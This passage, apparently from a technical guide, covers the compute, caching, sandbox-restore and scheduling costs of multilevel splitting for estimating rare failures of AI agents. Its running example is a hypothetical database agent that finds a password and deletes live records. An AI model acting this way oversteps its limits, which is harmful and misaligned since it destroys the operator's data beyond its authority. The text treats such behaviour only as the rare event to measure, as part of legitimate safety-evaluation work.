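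Sibling branches use the same tool results, so standard advice for saving money through caching can also be wrong for branching. Lumer and colleagues recommend caching the fixed instructions but not the tool results, because other sessions won't use those results. An evaluator who followed this advice would pay full price for the history in every branch.

When the context gets too long, many agents compact it by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, and the server then has to process everything from the first changed token onward. This happens in naive runs too. Branching from a state saved just after compaction takes less compute than branching from one saved just before, because in the second case every branch has to write its own summary.

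### Limits on memory

Branches have long contexts from their first step, so each takes up more memory than an average full run. *ArborKV* (2026) finds that branching and backtracking greatly enlarge the KV cache, and *CacheWise* (2026) reports that when many long sessions exceed the accelerator's memory, the server keeps evicting and rebuilding the same caches.

Suppose a server can cache a million tokens. A full run of the database agent holds about 30,000 tokens on average over its 40 steps, so about 33 fit at once. A branch from step 30 holds about 52,500, so only 19 fit if each has its own copy of the prefix. About 83 fit if groups of 10 share a copy. Sharing therefore determines whether branches run with more or less parallelism than full runs. To keep the server from filling up, Sha and colleagues start no new episodes while more than 75% of the cache memory is in use.

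### What to log

Along with the token counts for each request, the evaluator should record whether it was the first request of a branch. Anthropic and OpenAI return the cached count with each response, and vLLM keeps running totals. A low cached count on a first request shows that the branch started cold, and a few more records show why:

| Cause | What to log | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
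| Eviction during a stage or tool call | Idle time before each request | Misses follow long waits |
| Branches on different servers | Server name and launch time | Only the first branch on each server misses |
| Changed prompt | Exact tokens of each prompt | The branch's prompt differs from the saved one at an early token |
| Compaction | Prompt length at each step | The prompt gets shorter and the cached count drops |
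| Full memory | Cache memory in use, evictions and queueing time | Misses and delays rise with the number of concurrent branches |

Hosted services don't usually reveal which machine handled a request, but the evaluator can resend the same branches more slowly. If the cache misses disappear, routing or simultaneous launches probably caused them.

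## What restoring the environment costs

To start a branch of the database agent at step 30, the evaluator has to restore the conversation so far, the files, the running processes with their memory, and any outside service that the agent has changed. By then the agent may have edited files, installed packages, set shell variables and opened a connection to the database, and its next command depends on all of this still being in place.

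Naive Monte Carlo needs a clean sandbox for every run, so a fair comparison includes the overhead of starting a run for both methods, plus any additional overhead from branching.

### What a cheap restore leaves out

The restore that takes the least work brings back only the conversation. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes, measures how often that is enough. The researchers took tasks that agents had solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each, and restored it in several ways. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, only 8% to 13% still succeeded when only the conversation was restored. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% to 42%, and restoring everything raised it to 100%. On SWE-bench, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because those agents rarely leave a process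 running that later steps depend on.

According to DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, saving a container as a new image keeps edited files and installed packages but loses the shell's context, running services and background jobs. The evaluator then has to rebuild the missing parts by replaying earlier commands, and the time this takes counts toward the branch's total run time.

Agents that operate a desktop need the most state restored. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists browser tabs, cookies, windows, clipboard contents and terminal sessions among what a branch must carry. One of its test desktops, with a Chromium browser open, had 168 running processes, and each separate copy would have needed about 2 GB of memory.

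### Saving once and restoring for every branch

The evaluator takes one snapshot per saved state and stores it until the next stage no longer needs it. It restores a snapshot once for each branch. The first steps after a restore may run slowly while the machine fetches or copies the remaining memory from the snapshot.

The most detailed timings come from *DeltaBox*, a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. On coding tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. The tests compared it with two sandboxes that save whole virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox, and with copying the files and replaying all earlier actions:

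| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Copying and replaying | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving doesn't delay the agent. It restores quickly by duplicating a frozen copy of the process that it keeps in memory. If that copy is gone, it reads the state back from storage in about 9 ms. In the last row, copying the files took only 4% of the 14.2 seconds, while restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45% and rerunning the earlier actions took 51%.

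In a tree search over coding tasks, saving and restoring the environment took 39% to 51% of the total time on the two virtual-machine sandboxes and 1% to 2% on DeltaBox. Multilevel splitting would spend a much smaller share of its time this way, because each branch restores once and then runs on, whereas the search saved about 26 times and restored about 28 times in every 30 iterations. The median turn in the Terminal-Bench runs of Wu and colleagues lasted 3.34 seconds, so a 40-step run at that speed would take about 134 seconds. A restore on either virtual-machine sandbox would add less than 0.5% to that time, and copying and replaying would add 11%.

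So an evaluator gains little from cutting restore time from half a second to two milliseconds, and may lose more work in a crash. DeltaBox gets part of its speed from running all branches of a task inside one virtual machine, where they share an operating-system kernel. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that crashed the kernel by searching every file on the machine for a piece of text. On a shared kernel, a crash like that would end all the sibling branches too, and the evaluator would have to rerun them. Separate machines are therefore worth the extra half second when testing for destructive behavior.

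Memory-heavy software changes these proportions. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a commercial chip-design program that keeps gigabytes of data in memory. For the smaller of two designs, the program's own save function took 11.4 seconds, and loading the saved file into a new process took 75.1 seconds. For the larger design, saving and loading together took 185.7 seconds. Copying the live container took 1.0 and 3.0 seconds respectively, because the copy and the original share all memory that neither has changed. For ten branches of the smaller design, loading would take about 12.5 minutes of machine time, compared with about 10 seconds for ten live copies.

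### Storage and slow first accesses

In the four-level procedure for the database agent, with 1,000 runs per stage, about 100 runs reach each level. If each saved state is 1 GB, a level needs about 100 GB of storage. The evaluator can delete those snapshots once the next stage has finished, but deletion may not be automatic. E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026).

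Saved states should be kept on disk rather than in memory. In the *DeltaBox* tests, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots when no saved states were removed. Moving them to disk raises the restore time from 2 to 9 ms, which is negligible in a run of several minutes.

A fast restore postpones some of the copying. Restored environments share memory, and the first time one writes to a shared 4 KB page, it has to pause while the machine makes a private copy of that page. *Aquifer* (2026) finds that small virtual machines restored from shared snapshots write to almost every page they touch. DeltaBox can copy pages early, in the background, but this increased memory use more than fivefold. The option is off by default because the delays are small compared with model and tool time.

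The memory saved by branching can shrink as the branches run. In tests by Guo and colleagues, six live copies of the larger chip design used 72% less memory than six separate processes just after the fork, but only 34% less once each copy had done some work. An evaluator who sets the number of branches by memory use in the first second will run out of memory partway through the stage. To measure how much time branching adds, the evaluator can compare the first few steps of a branch with the same steps in an uninterrupted run.

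### When a whole stage starts at once

The timings so far are for one operation at a time, but the branches of a fixed-effort stage are ready to start together.

Wu and colleagues measured how long saving takes when many sandboxes on one machine save at the same moment. File snapshots took no more than 22 ms each, but dumping process memory was much slower. Sixteen simultaneous dumps of 128 MB took 1.3 seconds, and 64 simultaneous dumps of 1 GB took 47 seconds, even on fast local disks. Saving the full state after every turn made Terminal-Bench runs take up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on the machine, but caused almost no slowdown with 16.

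Splitting needs far fewer snapshots than that. With 1,000 runs in each of its four stages, the database agent takes about 94,000 steps, but the evaluator saves only when a run first reaches one of the three intermediate levels, which happens about 300 times. This requires a check that detects each level during the run. If a judge reads the transcripts only afterwards, or if adaptive splitting sets the level after the runs have ended, the evaluator has to save many more states in advance. Even then, most turns need no snapshot. Wu and colleagues found that over 75% of turns changed nothing that a restore would have to bring back, and their system detects and skips these turns. With this system, runs that crashed once took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones.

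The restores are harder to avoid. The 47-second result implies a save rate of about 1.4 GB per second. If restoring runs at the same rate, starting 100 branches of 1 GB each on one machine would take about 74 seconds, more than half of the 134 seconds that a full run takes. But in the four-level procedure, ten branches share each saved state. If the evaluator places those ten on the same machine and lets them share memory, the machine would read only ten states for the 100 branches, which would take about 7 seconds, or 5% of a run.

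In measurements on real systems, sharing memory between copies made them faster to create. Making sixteen copies of a desktop at once took more than 50 seconds with a standard save-and-restore tool and about 10 seconds with *TClone*, which shares unchanged memory. DeltaBox started up to 64 branches from one saved state in 0.55 to 5.1 ms per branch. Including the time to confirm that every branch had inherited the right memory, it was 10 to 25 times as fast as the two virtual-machine sandboxes.

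Naive Monte Carlo also has bursts, since its runs can all start at once. *DSec*, DeepSeek's platform for training and evaluating agents, handles jobs that request up to 32,000 sandboxes. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, the job took 1.71 times as long when the machines downloaded every disk image in full before starting as when they fetched data only when a container read it. In a sample of DSec's workload, containers read 4% to 13% of their image data. An evaluation that runs one task thousands of times needs less downloading, because each machine can keep the single image it needs.

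### The database agent with restore and replay

The gain of about 118 for the four-level procedure was calculated as if restoring the environment took no compute. The table shows how the gain changes when starting a run does take compute, measured in units of one trajectory's compute. As before, the figures are illustrative calculations that assume every step uses the same amount of compute.

| Cost of starting | One naive run | All four stages, one run each | Gain |
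|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 2.35 | 118 |
| 5% of a trajectory for any run, fresh or branched | 1.05 | 2.55 | 114 |
| 50% of a trajectory for any run, fresh or branched | 1.50 | 4.35 | 96 |
| Full replay of the prefix for every branch | 1.00 | 3.85 | 72 |

A 5% startup overhead hardly matters, because naive runs incur it too. If only branches incurred it, the gain would be 111. In both cases, a higher overhead favors fewer levels, as the earlier calculation of the best number of levels showed.

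Full replay adds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 units of compute to the last three stages, whose branches start at steps 10, 20 and 30. For a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator now needs about 13,860 units instead of 8,460.

Replay can reduce the gain only so far, because a replayed prefix and its continuation together make up at most one full trajectory. Even if every branch were that long, the gain would still be 69, as calculated earlier. The loss is also limited for rarer failures. With six evenly spaced levels, each passed by 1 run in 10, the failure has a probability of one in a million, and replay lowers the gain from about 5,700 to about 3,220, a factor of 1.8. Adding more levels of this kind raises the factor slowly, but never above 2.1, while each added level makes the gain several times larger. For common failures, the gain is small to begin with, and replay can remove it entirely.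 A later section calculates the failure rates at which this happens.

Replaying the prefix to restore the environment eliminates the gain from the simpler design, which forks every run without selecting the dangerous ones, because that gain comes entirely from not repeating the prefix.

A gain of 72 is also pessimistic, because it counts a replayed step as equal to a new one. The evaluator can re-execute the agent's recorded actions without running the model, and the time this saves depends on how the agent's time is split between the model and its tools. In the runs of Wu and colleagues, the median turn of SWE-agent took 3.7 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. For Claude Code the medians were 3.1 and 0.4 seconds, and for iFlow, another command-line agent, 1.8 and 1.5 seconds. If every step of the database agent took these times and replay repeated only the tool part, the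 gain measured in time would be about 116, 110 and 92, respectively. Medians don't reflect occasional very long tool calls, so the gain would be smaller for an agent that compiles a large project early on.

An evaluator who lets the model generate the prefix again wastes much more compute. Wu and colleagues counted tokens for training rollouts that branched from a random point in an earlier run. Starting from the saved state instead of running the prefix again used 40% fewer tokens with one branch and 64% fewer with five.

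### Choosing between a snapshot and a replay

Let saving a state take time $t_s$, restoring it $t_r$, and rebuilding it by replay $t_p$, which includes starting a clean sandbox. With $B$ branches from the state, a snapshot takes $t_s+B\,t_r$ and replay takes $B\,t_p$. The snapshot is faster if

$$t_p > t_r+\frac{t_s}{B}$$

Only the part of $t_s$ that the agent has to wait for counts towards elapsed time. If storage is expensive, the evaluator can convert all the times to money and add the cost of storing the state to $t_s$.

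With E2B's times and ten branches per state, the right-hand side is about 0.53 seconds. Replaying two steps takes longer than that at 0.4 seconds of tool time per step. With the chip-design program's own save function, the right-hand side is 76 seconds, so replay is faster whenever the evaluator can rebuild the prefix in less time. At 0.4 seconds per step, 76 seconds would cover about 190 steps, though the steps of such a program usually take much longer.

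Running more branches from each state lowers the average time per branch when using a snapshot, but never below the time it takes to restore the snapshot. If rebuilding the state by replay takes less time than that, replay is faster for any number of branches. This can happen at the first level of an evaluation, when the agent has done little more than read a few files.

The evaluator can also restore an earlier snapshot and replay only the steps since then. *DeltaBox* has an option that does this for commands that only read. In one test, 77% of the snapshots followed such steps, and the option skipped nearly all the work of taking them. *DSec* used to recover interrupted runs from a log of commands, reusing the recorded results of completed commands instead of running them again. A branch has to rerun only the commands that changed the sandbox, because the model needs just the recorded output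 of the read-only ones. Since most turns change nothing, replay can skip most of the prefix, but it saves less time than the number of skipped steps suggests if the remaining steps are slow installations and builds.

### Services outside the sandbox

A sandbox snapshot doesn't include live websites, payment providers or a company's real mail server. Open connections to these services are also a problem when a rollout branches, because a server can't treat ten branches as one client. *TClone* closes all outside connections at the fork, and each branch opens its own. Reconnecting takes little time if the agent has only been downloading packages or reading pages. But if it has placed an order, the order still exists in every branch, and emails and payments can't be undone.

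For some services, the evaluator can reverse the agent's changes. *Planarian* does this for databases by recording the old values before each change. In its tests, each database request took 1.3 times as long, but whole tasks took only 3% longer, including the time for snapshots and undoing changes. However, only one branch can use the service at a time. If the database agent had a single account with such a service and each step took 3.34 seconds, the 1,000 branches of the third stage would have to run one after another, which would take nearly 18 hours. Undoing changes also restores only earlier states of the same run, so to switch to the saved state of another run, the evaluator has to repeat that run's changes. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create branches of their own data, which removes both limits.

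Otherwise the evaluator has to simulate the service. A stand-in that runs inside the sandbox, such as a copy of the customer database, adds its files and memory to the snapshot. If the service can't be installed locally, a language model can write its responses. The simulated service's state is then only text, which takes almost no space to save, but every response uses tokens.

The database agent's tools return about 1,200 tokens per step. If a model wrote all of these results at the token prices assumed earlier, its output alone would cost 6,000 units per step, or 240,000 per run, compared with 225,000 for the agent itself. This would more than double the cost of a full run. A model at a tenth of the price would raise it by about 11%.

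The effect on the gain depends on whether naive Monte Carlo also needs the simulator. If both methods use the more token-intensive simulator, the gain in tokens rises slightly, from 105 to about 111, because a simulated response uses the same number of tokens early or late in a run. If naive runs could use a real test service that consumed no tokens, and only the branching procedure needed the simulator, the gain would fall to about 54.

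## Uneven step costs and long tool calls

In most of the examples so far, every step of the database agent takes the same time. A real agent may read a file in half a second and then spend half an hour compiling a project. Long tool calls affect how many runs each stage should have, where to fork and how long the evaluator waits for an answer.

### How much time tools take

*TraceLab* contains about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday coding sessions. Tools took about 60% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's final answer, and the model took about 40%. The 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Tool time per request had a median of 0.3 seconds and a mean of 2.5 minutes, and it exceeded 34 minutes for the slowest 1% of requests.

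Some of those long calls were questions to the developer or jobs for a second agent. An unattended evaluation has no developer to wait for, so its longest calls are probably shorter. Tools do take a smaller share of the time on benchmarks. *SPORK* (2026) reports 16% on customer-service tasks, 19% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 37% on BrowseComp, which requires long web searches. The median BrowseComp call took 1.19 seconds, but 1 in 20 took 70 seconds or more. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found shares from 13% to 48%, the highest on command-line tasks. At the other extreme, *ToolSpec* (2026) measured a 72-billion-parameter model that spent up to 96% of the time writing its tool calls.

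The share of time spent on tools also varies widely between tasks for the same agent. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software tasks, using two different models. After startup, tools took an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with the other, but single runs ranged from 0% to 86%. Three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agents mostly read files in the first 30% of a run and ran most of their shell commands between 40% and 80%. Running tests took up the most shell time, so slow calls tended to come after the point where an evaluator might want to fork.

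### How many runs to give each stage

The four-level procedure has so far used the same number of runs in every stage. When some stages need more compute than others, it is better to do more runs in the stages that need less.

Let $n_k$ be the number of runs in stage $k$ and $c_k$ their average cost, and write $v_k=(1-p_k)/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the chance of passing the stage. The relative variance of the estimate is then approximately $\sum v_k/n_k$, and the total cost is $\sum n_kc_k$. One more run in stage $k$ lowers the variance by about $v_k/n_k^2$ and costs $c_k$. At the best allocation, an extra unit of compute lowers the variance equally in every stage, so $v_k/(n_k^2c_k)$ is the same for all of them. This gives

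$$n_k\propto\sqrt{\frac{v_k}{c_k}}$$

and the work-normalized relative variance becomes

$$\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{v_kc_k}\Big)^2\quad\text{instead of}\quad\Big(\sum_kv_k\Big)\Big(\sum_kc_k\Big)$$

for equal numbers of runs.

An illustrative example has four stages, each passed by 1 run in 10, so every $v_k$ is 9. A run takes 1 unit of compute in each of the first three stages and 10 in the last. With equal numbers of runs in each stage, the product of relative variance and compute is $36\times13=468$. The best allocation has 316 runs in the last stage for every 1,000 in each of the others and reduces the product to about 342, which means 27% less compute for the same variance.

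The saving is much smaller for the database agent, whose stages use 0.925, 0.7, 0.475 and 0.25 units of compute because runs that miss a level continue to the end. The best allocation is about 1,000, 1,150, 1,400 and 1,920 runs. It lowers the product by about 5%, from 84.6 to 80.3, and raises the gain from 118 to 124. Reallocation is therefore worthwhile only if the stages differ a lot in the compute they use. With four equally hard stages, it can save at most three quarters of the compute, and it saves that much only when one stage uses vastly more than the rest.

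Several papers on splitting contain versions of this rule. *Rare Event Simulation for Steady-State Probabilities via Recurrency Cycles* derives it for equal costs, where $n_k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_k}$. Shortle and Chen (2008), in *A Preliminary Study of Optimal Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, allow unequal costs and make $n_k\sqrt{c_kp_k}$ the same in every stage. When the $p_k$ are small, $v_k$ is close to $1/p_k$, so $n_k$ is approximately proportional to $\sqrt{v_k/c_k}$. *MARS* (2024) derives the same square root of variance over cost for splitting light paths in computer graphics.

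Gupta and Juneja also extend their method to stretches with unequal costs, but the number of runs still can't fall from one stretch to the next. If four stretches contribute equally to the variance and cost 1, 1, 1 and 10, their rule gives every stretch the same number of runs, so no run forks. Multilevel splitting can start fewer runs in the expensive last stage because it doesn't have to continue every saved state.

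The evaluator doesn't know the $p_k$ and $c_k$ beforehand and has to estimate them from a pilot. Gupta and Juneja spend part of the budget on ordinary runs, use them to choose the allocation, and keep their results in the final estimate. They weight the pilot by its share of the budget, which doesn't depend on the pilot's results, so the combined estimate stays unbiased. On a test process with known variances, the pilot-based allocation lowered the mean error by 14.0%, 18.8% and 21.8% with 9, 19 and 39 possible forks. An allocation based on the true variances lowered it by 13.9%, 22.8% and 22.4%, so relying on a pilot lost little of the improvement. For a rare failure, the pilot has to be a small splitting procedure itself, because ordinary runs would almost never reach the later stages.

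Long tool calls make the costs hard to estimate. If 1% of runs contain a very slow call, a pilot of 50 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. But moderate errors in the estimates add little compute, because the rule depends only on the square root of the cost. In the example with costs 1, 1, 1 and 10, an evaluator who estimates the last stage's cost at 5 needs only 3% more compute than one who knows it is 10.

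### A slow call before or after the fork

Branching can give very different gains for two agents that spend the same average time in tools, because the gains depend on when the long calls happen. The evaluator runs a 30-minute build only once if it comes before the fork, since all the branches share it, but has to run it in every branch if it comes after.

Suppose the database agent's 40 steps take 3 minutes in total, and every run also contains one 30-minute build. The build takes as long as 10 trajectories without a build, so a naive run takes 11 units of machine time. The table shows the gain in machine time for builds at three steps.

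| When the build runs | Average cost of a run in stages 1 to 4 | Gain, equal runs | Gain, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5, before the first level | 10.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.25 | 247 | 430 |
| Step 12, just after the first level | 9.9, 10.7, 0.5, 0.25 | 143 | 211 |
| Step 35, after the third level | 9.9, 9.7, 9.5, 10.25 | 78 | 78 |

The late build makes all four stages use a lot of compute, because runs that miss a level also continue to step 35 and start the build. Allocation can't help there, since the stages use nearly the same amount of compute.

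The evaluator can move the first level from step 10, where the agent finds the password, to just after the build at step 12. The ten branches from each state then share one build, which raises the gain from 143 to 248 with equal runs and from 211 to 435 with the best allocation. A run that connects to the live database without finishing a build must still count as having passed the new level.

Moving the level doesn't help with the build at step 35, because by then there is little left to branch. Before the build starts, the evaluator can instead use Russian roulette, as described earlier, to stop most of the runs that have missed a level. Continuing 1 in 10 of these runs and multiplying the weight of each continued run by 10 raises the gain from 78 to about 221, or 291 with the best allocation. These figures assume that no run reaches a level late.

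### Reusing tool results

The gain of 430 for an early build is partly an artifact of assuming that naive Monte Carlo repeats an identical build in every run. If the build always gives the same result, the evaluator can run it once, store the result and use it for both methods. The build then adds almost no compute to either method, and the gain returns to about 124.

The evaluator can reuse a stored result only if everything the call depends on is unchanged. For a build, this includes the command, source files, installed packages and environment variables. The evaluator also has to restore the files that the build produced, since the agent may run them later. Zheng and colleagues found that in 85% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. These repeats took 7% to 21% of the total time, but the evaluator can't safely skip them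 just because the command is identical. An agent often repeats a test because it has just changed the code, and a stored result would make the change appear to have no effect.

Random results are harder to reuse. Suppose the agent searches the web, 1 search in 100 returns a misleading page, and that page causes half of all failures. An evaluator who stores one search result and gives it to every run will usually store an ordinary page and report about half the true failure rate. One time in 100, the stored page is the misleading one and the estimate is about 50 times too high. These errors average out over many evaluations, but adding runs to a single evaluation doesn't reduce them.

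Reusing a tool call's result is safe if the call is deterministic, or if its randomness isn't part of what the evaluator wants to estimate. For instance, an evaluator who wants the failure rate for one fixed copy of a website can freeze that copy for both methods. Sibling branches can always share the result of a call made before the fork, because each new starting run makes its own call.

### Waiting between stages

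Total machine time says little about how long the evaluator waits. A fixed-effort stage can't end before its slowest run.

Suppose every run or branch has a 1% chance of containing a one-hour call, and each stage has 900 runs. The chance that a stage contains no such call is $0.99^{900}$, or about 1 in 8,500. Almost every stage therefore takes an hour, and four stages take four hours, even though a typical run takes 3 minutes.

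Dividing the evaluation into ten independent procedures with 90 runs per stage still leaves a 74% chance that at least one of them takes four hours, because each has a 13% chance of a slow call in all four stages.

With a fixed splitting factor, each run that reaches a level gets its ten branches immediately, without waiting for the other runs. Every path from a first prompt to the end of a branch is one ordinary trajectory, so with enough machines the whole procedure usually takes little more than an hour. As described earlier, though, the number of runs can grow out of control or drop to zero if the factor is wrong.

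Adaptive multilevel splitting waits after every batch of replacements. For the database agent, with 230 runs and one replacement at a time, it waits about 2,100 times.

The next table compares designs that reach a relative standard error of about 20% for a failure with probability 1 in 10,000. The adaptive design assumes a graded score that rises evenly over the run.

| Method | Machine-hours | Elapsed time with enough machines |
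|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, 250,000 runs | 15,000 | 1 hour |
| Fixed effort, 900 runs in each of four stages | 142 | 4 hours |
| Splitting factor of 10, 900 starting runs | 142 on average | 1 hour |
| Adaptive, 230 runs, 23 replaced at a time | 84 | 21 hours |
| Adaptive, 230 runs, 1 replaced at a time | about 84 | 75 hours |

The adaptive method uses the least machine time and takes by far the longest.

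Whether naive Monte Carlo finishes before fixed effort depends on the number of machines. If the naive runs need $W$ machine-hours in total and the longest run takes $L$ hours, $M$ machines finish them in at most about $W/M+L$ hours. Fixed effort with $m$ stages takes about $mL$. Naive Monte Carlo is therefore sooner if

$$M>\frac{W}{(m-1)L}$$

which here means more than 5,000 machines. It still uses about 106 times as much machine time. For a failure ten times as rare, with one more level, the threshold rises to 37,500 machines. So an evaluator in a hurry may reasonably choose naive Monte Carlo for a fairly common failure, but rarely for a very rare one.

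The evaluator should also release machines while a stage waits, or give them other work. Keeping 900 machines for all four hours takes up over 3,600 machine-hours, even though the runs use only 142. This reduces the saving relative to naive Monte Carlo from 106-fold to about 4-fold. An evaluation with many tasks can avoid most of this waste by running stages of one task while another waits. This shortens the evaluation as a whole, although each task still takes four hours.

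Starting the next stage early, from whichever runs have reached the level so far, also shortens the wait. But it fills the next stage with branches of fast runs, which biases the estimate if fast and slow runs go on to fail at different rates.

### Timeouts

Abandoning every run that exceeds a time limit shortens a stage, but it can hide rare failures. Even if the limit removes only 1% of runs, a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 can lie entirely within that 1%. If the database agent deletes live records only during hour-long cleanup scripts, an evaluator with a ten-minute limit will report a failure rate of zero. If instead the slowest 1% of runs never fail, leaving them out makes the estimate only about 1% too high.

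In splitting, errors compound across stages. Suppose 1% of the runs in each stage are slow, and half of these would reach the next level, compared with 10% of all runs. Counting the slow runs as misses makes each stage's fraction 5% too low and, over four stages, the final estimate 19% too low.

In a 1996 paper, Glasserman and colleagues calculated this kind of bias for their rule, which discards a run once its queue has shrunk by a set number of jobs. In their example, the queue serves jobs twice as fast as they arrive. With a limit of 5 jobs and 20 levels, the estimate is 19% too low. With a limit of 10 jobs, it is 0.4% too low for 20 levels and 2% too low for 50. The larger limit works well because a queue that has shrunk that far rarely grows back in time. An evaluator has no such reason to believe that an agent in the middle of a long tool call is harmless.

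Some time limits are part of the system under test. If the company stops its agents after two hours, a run that reaches this limit without deleting anything has ended without a failure. The evaluator should apply the same limit in both methods. A branch has to inherit the time its parent had already used, or a branch from step 30 would get more time than any real run. The clock should exclude the time a saved state spends waiting for its stage to start.

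Overloaded machines can cause timeouts that would never happen in real use. In the most extreme run Zheng and colleagues recorded, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at about 4 GB. Sibling branches often start the same tests at about the same time, so their peaks can coincide and cause commands to time out or crash for lack of memory. An evaluator who replaces the crashed branches with new ones will favor runs that need little memory. It is better to restore the state from just before the interrupted command and continue on a machine with enough memory.

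### Deadlines

A deadline biases the estimated failure rate even if the evaluator never abandons a run for being slow. Suppose each machine does one run after another for an hour. Half of all runs take 19 minutes and never fail, while the other half take 55 minutes and sometimes fail. A machine that starts with a long run finishes only that one, but a machine that starts with a short run can finish up to three. Long runs therefore make up 36% of the finished runs, and the failure rate among finished runs is 27% below the true rate. Adding machines reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

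*Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (Glynn and Heidelberger, 1991) analyzes this problem and several remedies. One remedy is to calculate the failure rate on each machine and then average those rates. In the example, half of the machines finish one long run and the other half finish only short ones, so the average is correct. This works as long as every machine finishes at least one run.

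If some runs outlast the deadline, no calculation on the finished runs can be right in every case. Glynn and Heidelberger's proof, applied to agents, compares two agents that behave identically in every run that finishes in time. In longer runs, one always fails and the other never does. Their data at the deadline look the same, but their failure rates differ.

The evaluator therefore has to let at least some runs continue past the deadline. Finishing every run removes the bias, but Glynn and Heidelberger report that, for a variety of run-time distributions, the time this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of machines. *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing* (2017) notes that waiting may be impractical on rented cloud machines. In *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?*, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2024) point out that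 not waiting for slow runs to finish can bias even estimators designed to be unbiased, because most of them take a random time to complete.

Glynn and Heidelberger's cheaper remedy is to finish only a subset chosen in advance. Suppose the evaluator starts 1,000 runs on 1,000 machines and selects 100 of them at random before seeing any results. At the deadline, the evaluator stops every unfinished run outside this subset and lets those within it continue. If $F_1$ of the 1,000 runs failed before the deadline and $F_2$ of the selected runs fail after it, the estimate is

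$$\hat p=\frac{F_1}{1000}+\frac{F_2}{100}$$

The first term estimates the probability of a failure before the deadline, and the second estimates the probability of a later failure. If 1% of runs are late, the evaluator waits for about one run instead of ten. The evaluator must choose the subset beforehand, because taking the first few late runs to finish would favor short runs again.

The same idea works within a stage of multilevel splitting, as another use of Russian roulette. For example, when a run exceeds 10 minutes, the evaluator continues it with probability 1/10 and multiplies its weight by 10. The run keeps this weight if it reaches the next level, and the evaluator must account for it when dividing the next stage's runs among the saved states. In the example with 900 runs per stage, the chance that a stage takes an hour falls from nearly 100% to 59%, and the average time for four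 stages falls from 4 hours to about 2.5. Roulette increases the variance, however, if many slow runs reach the next level.

A starting run and all its descendants form one family. With a fixed splitting factor, the families that come closest to failure have the most branches and usually take the longest. If the evaluator reports only the families that are complete at a deadline, most of them will be single runs that never reached the first level, and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator should fix the number of starting runs in advance and finish every family, or use Russian roulette on the late branches.

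For methods that use Markov chains to alter copied inputs, *Anytime Monte Carlo* (2016) instead gives each round a fixed amount of real time, so all processors are ready for the next round together. Each processor works on several chains in turn, and *Anytime Parallel Tempering* (2020) explains that ignoring the chain in progress at the deadline removes the bias towards slow computations. This works because every waiting chain already holds a valid sample. A new agent run has no outcome until it ends, so an evaluator can't ignore unfinished runs in the same way.

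## Measuring the gain in a real evaluation

The gain of about 118 for the four-level database agent comes from a formula that assumes all runs at a level are equally dangerous, which may not be true of real agents. An evaluator can check this assumption by repeating the whole procedure and seeing how much the estimates vary.

### Pilot, redesign and repetitions

The evaluator starts with a small splitting run, used only to inform the design. For the database agent, 200 runs in each of the four stages would use about 470 units of compute. (All figures for this agent are illustrative.) About 20 runs would pass each stage, so each estimated passing probability would have a relative error of about 21%. That is accurate enough to decide how many runs to give each stage.

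For every stage, the evaluator records:

- how many runs started and what share passed
- the average compute of a run that passes and of one that misses
- how often sibling branches agree, meaning how often the other branches from a state pass if one of them does
- the number of distinct ancestors, meaning how many different saved states, and how many different starting runs, the successful branches descend from.

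A few dozen complete trajectories without branching show what a naive run costs.

The evaluator then puts the pilot's passing rates and compute use into the earlier formulas to set the levels and the number of runs per stage, and redefines any level whose successes all descend from a few ancestors. After this the design stays fixed, because adjusting the levels until the estimates agree produces a design that looks precise partly by luck. For the same reason, the pilot's results stay out of the final estimate unless the evaluator has fixed their weight in advance, as Gupta and Juneja do.

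The last step is to run the entire procedure $K$ times from the first prompt, with fresh randomness and no saved states in common. Let $\bar p$ be the mean of the $K$ estimates, $s^2$ their sample variance, $\bar w$ the average compute of one repetition and $c_0$ the average compute of a full naive run. The measured gain is

$$\hat G=\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,c_0}{s^2\,\bar w}$$

The numerator is the work-normalized variance of naive Monte Carlo. Measuring it doesn't require a million runs, because the variance depends only on $p$.

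The repetitions can come out of the budget for the estimate itself. Instead of one procedure with 3,600 runs per stage, the evaluator of the database agent can do 20 procedures with 180 runs per stage for the same 8,460 units. Each estimate then has a relative standard error of about 46%, and their average has one of 10.4%, compared with 10% for the single large procedure. This lowers the gain from 118 to about 110, or to about 104 if the pilot's compute is included. Splitting the budget much further is a mistake, because with 100 repetitions of 36 runs per stage, the error of the average rises to 12% and about 9% of the repetitions return zero.

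### How precise a measured gain is

If the estimates follow a bell curve, the sample variance $s^2$ has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

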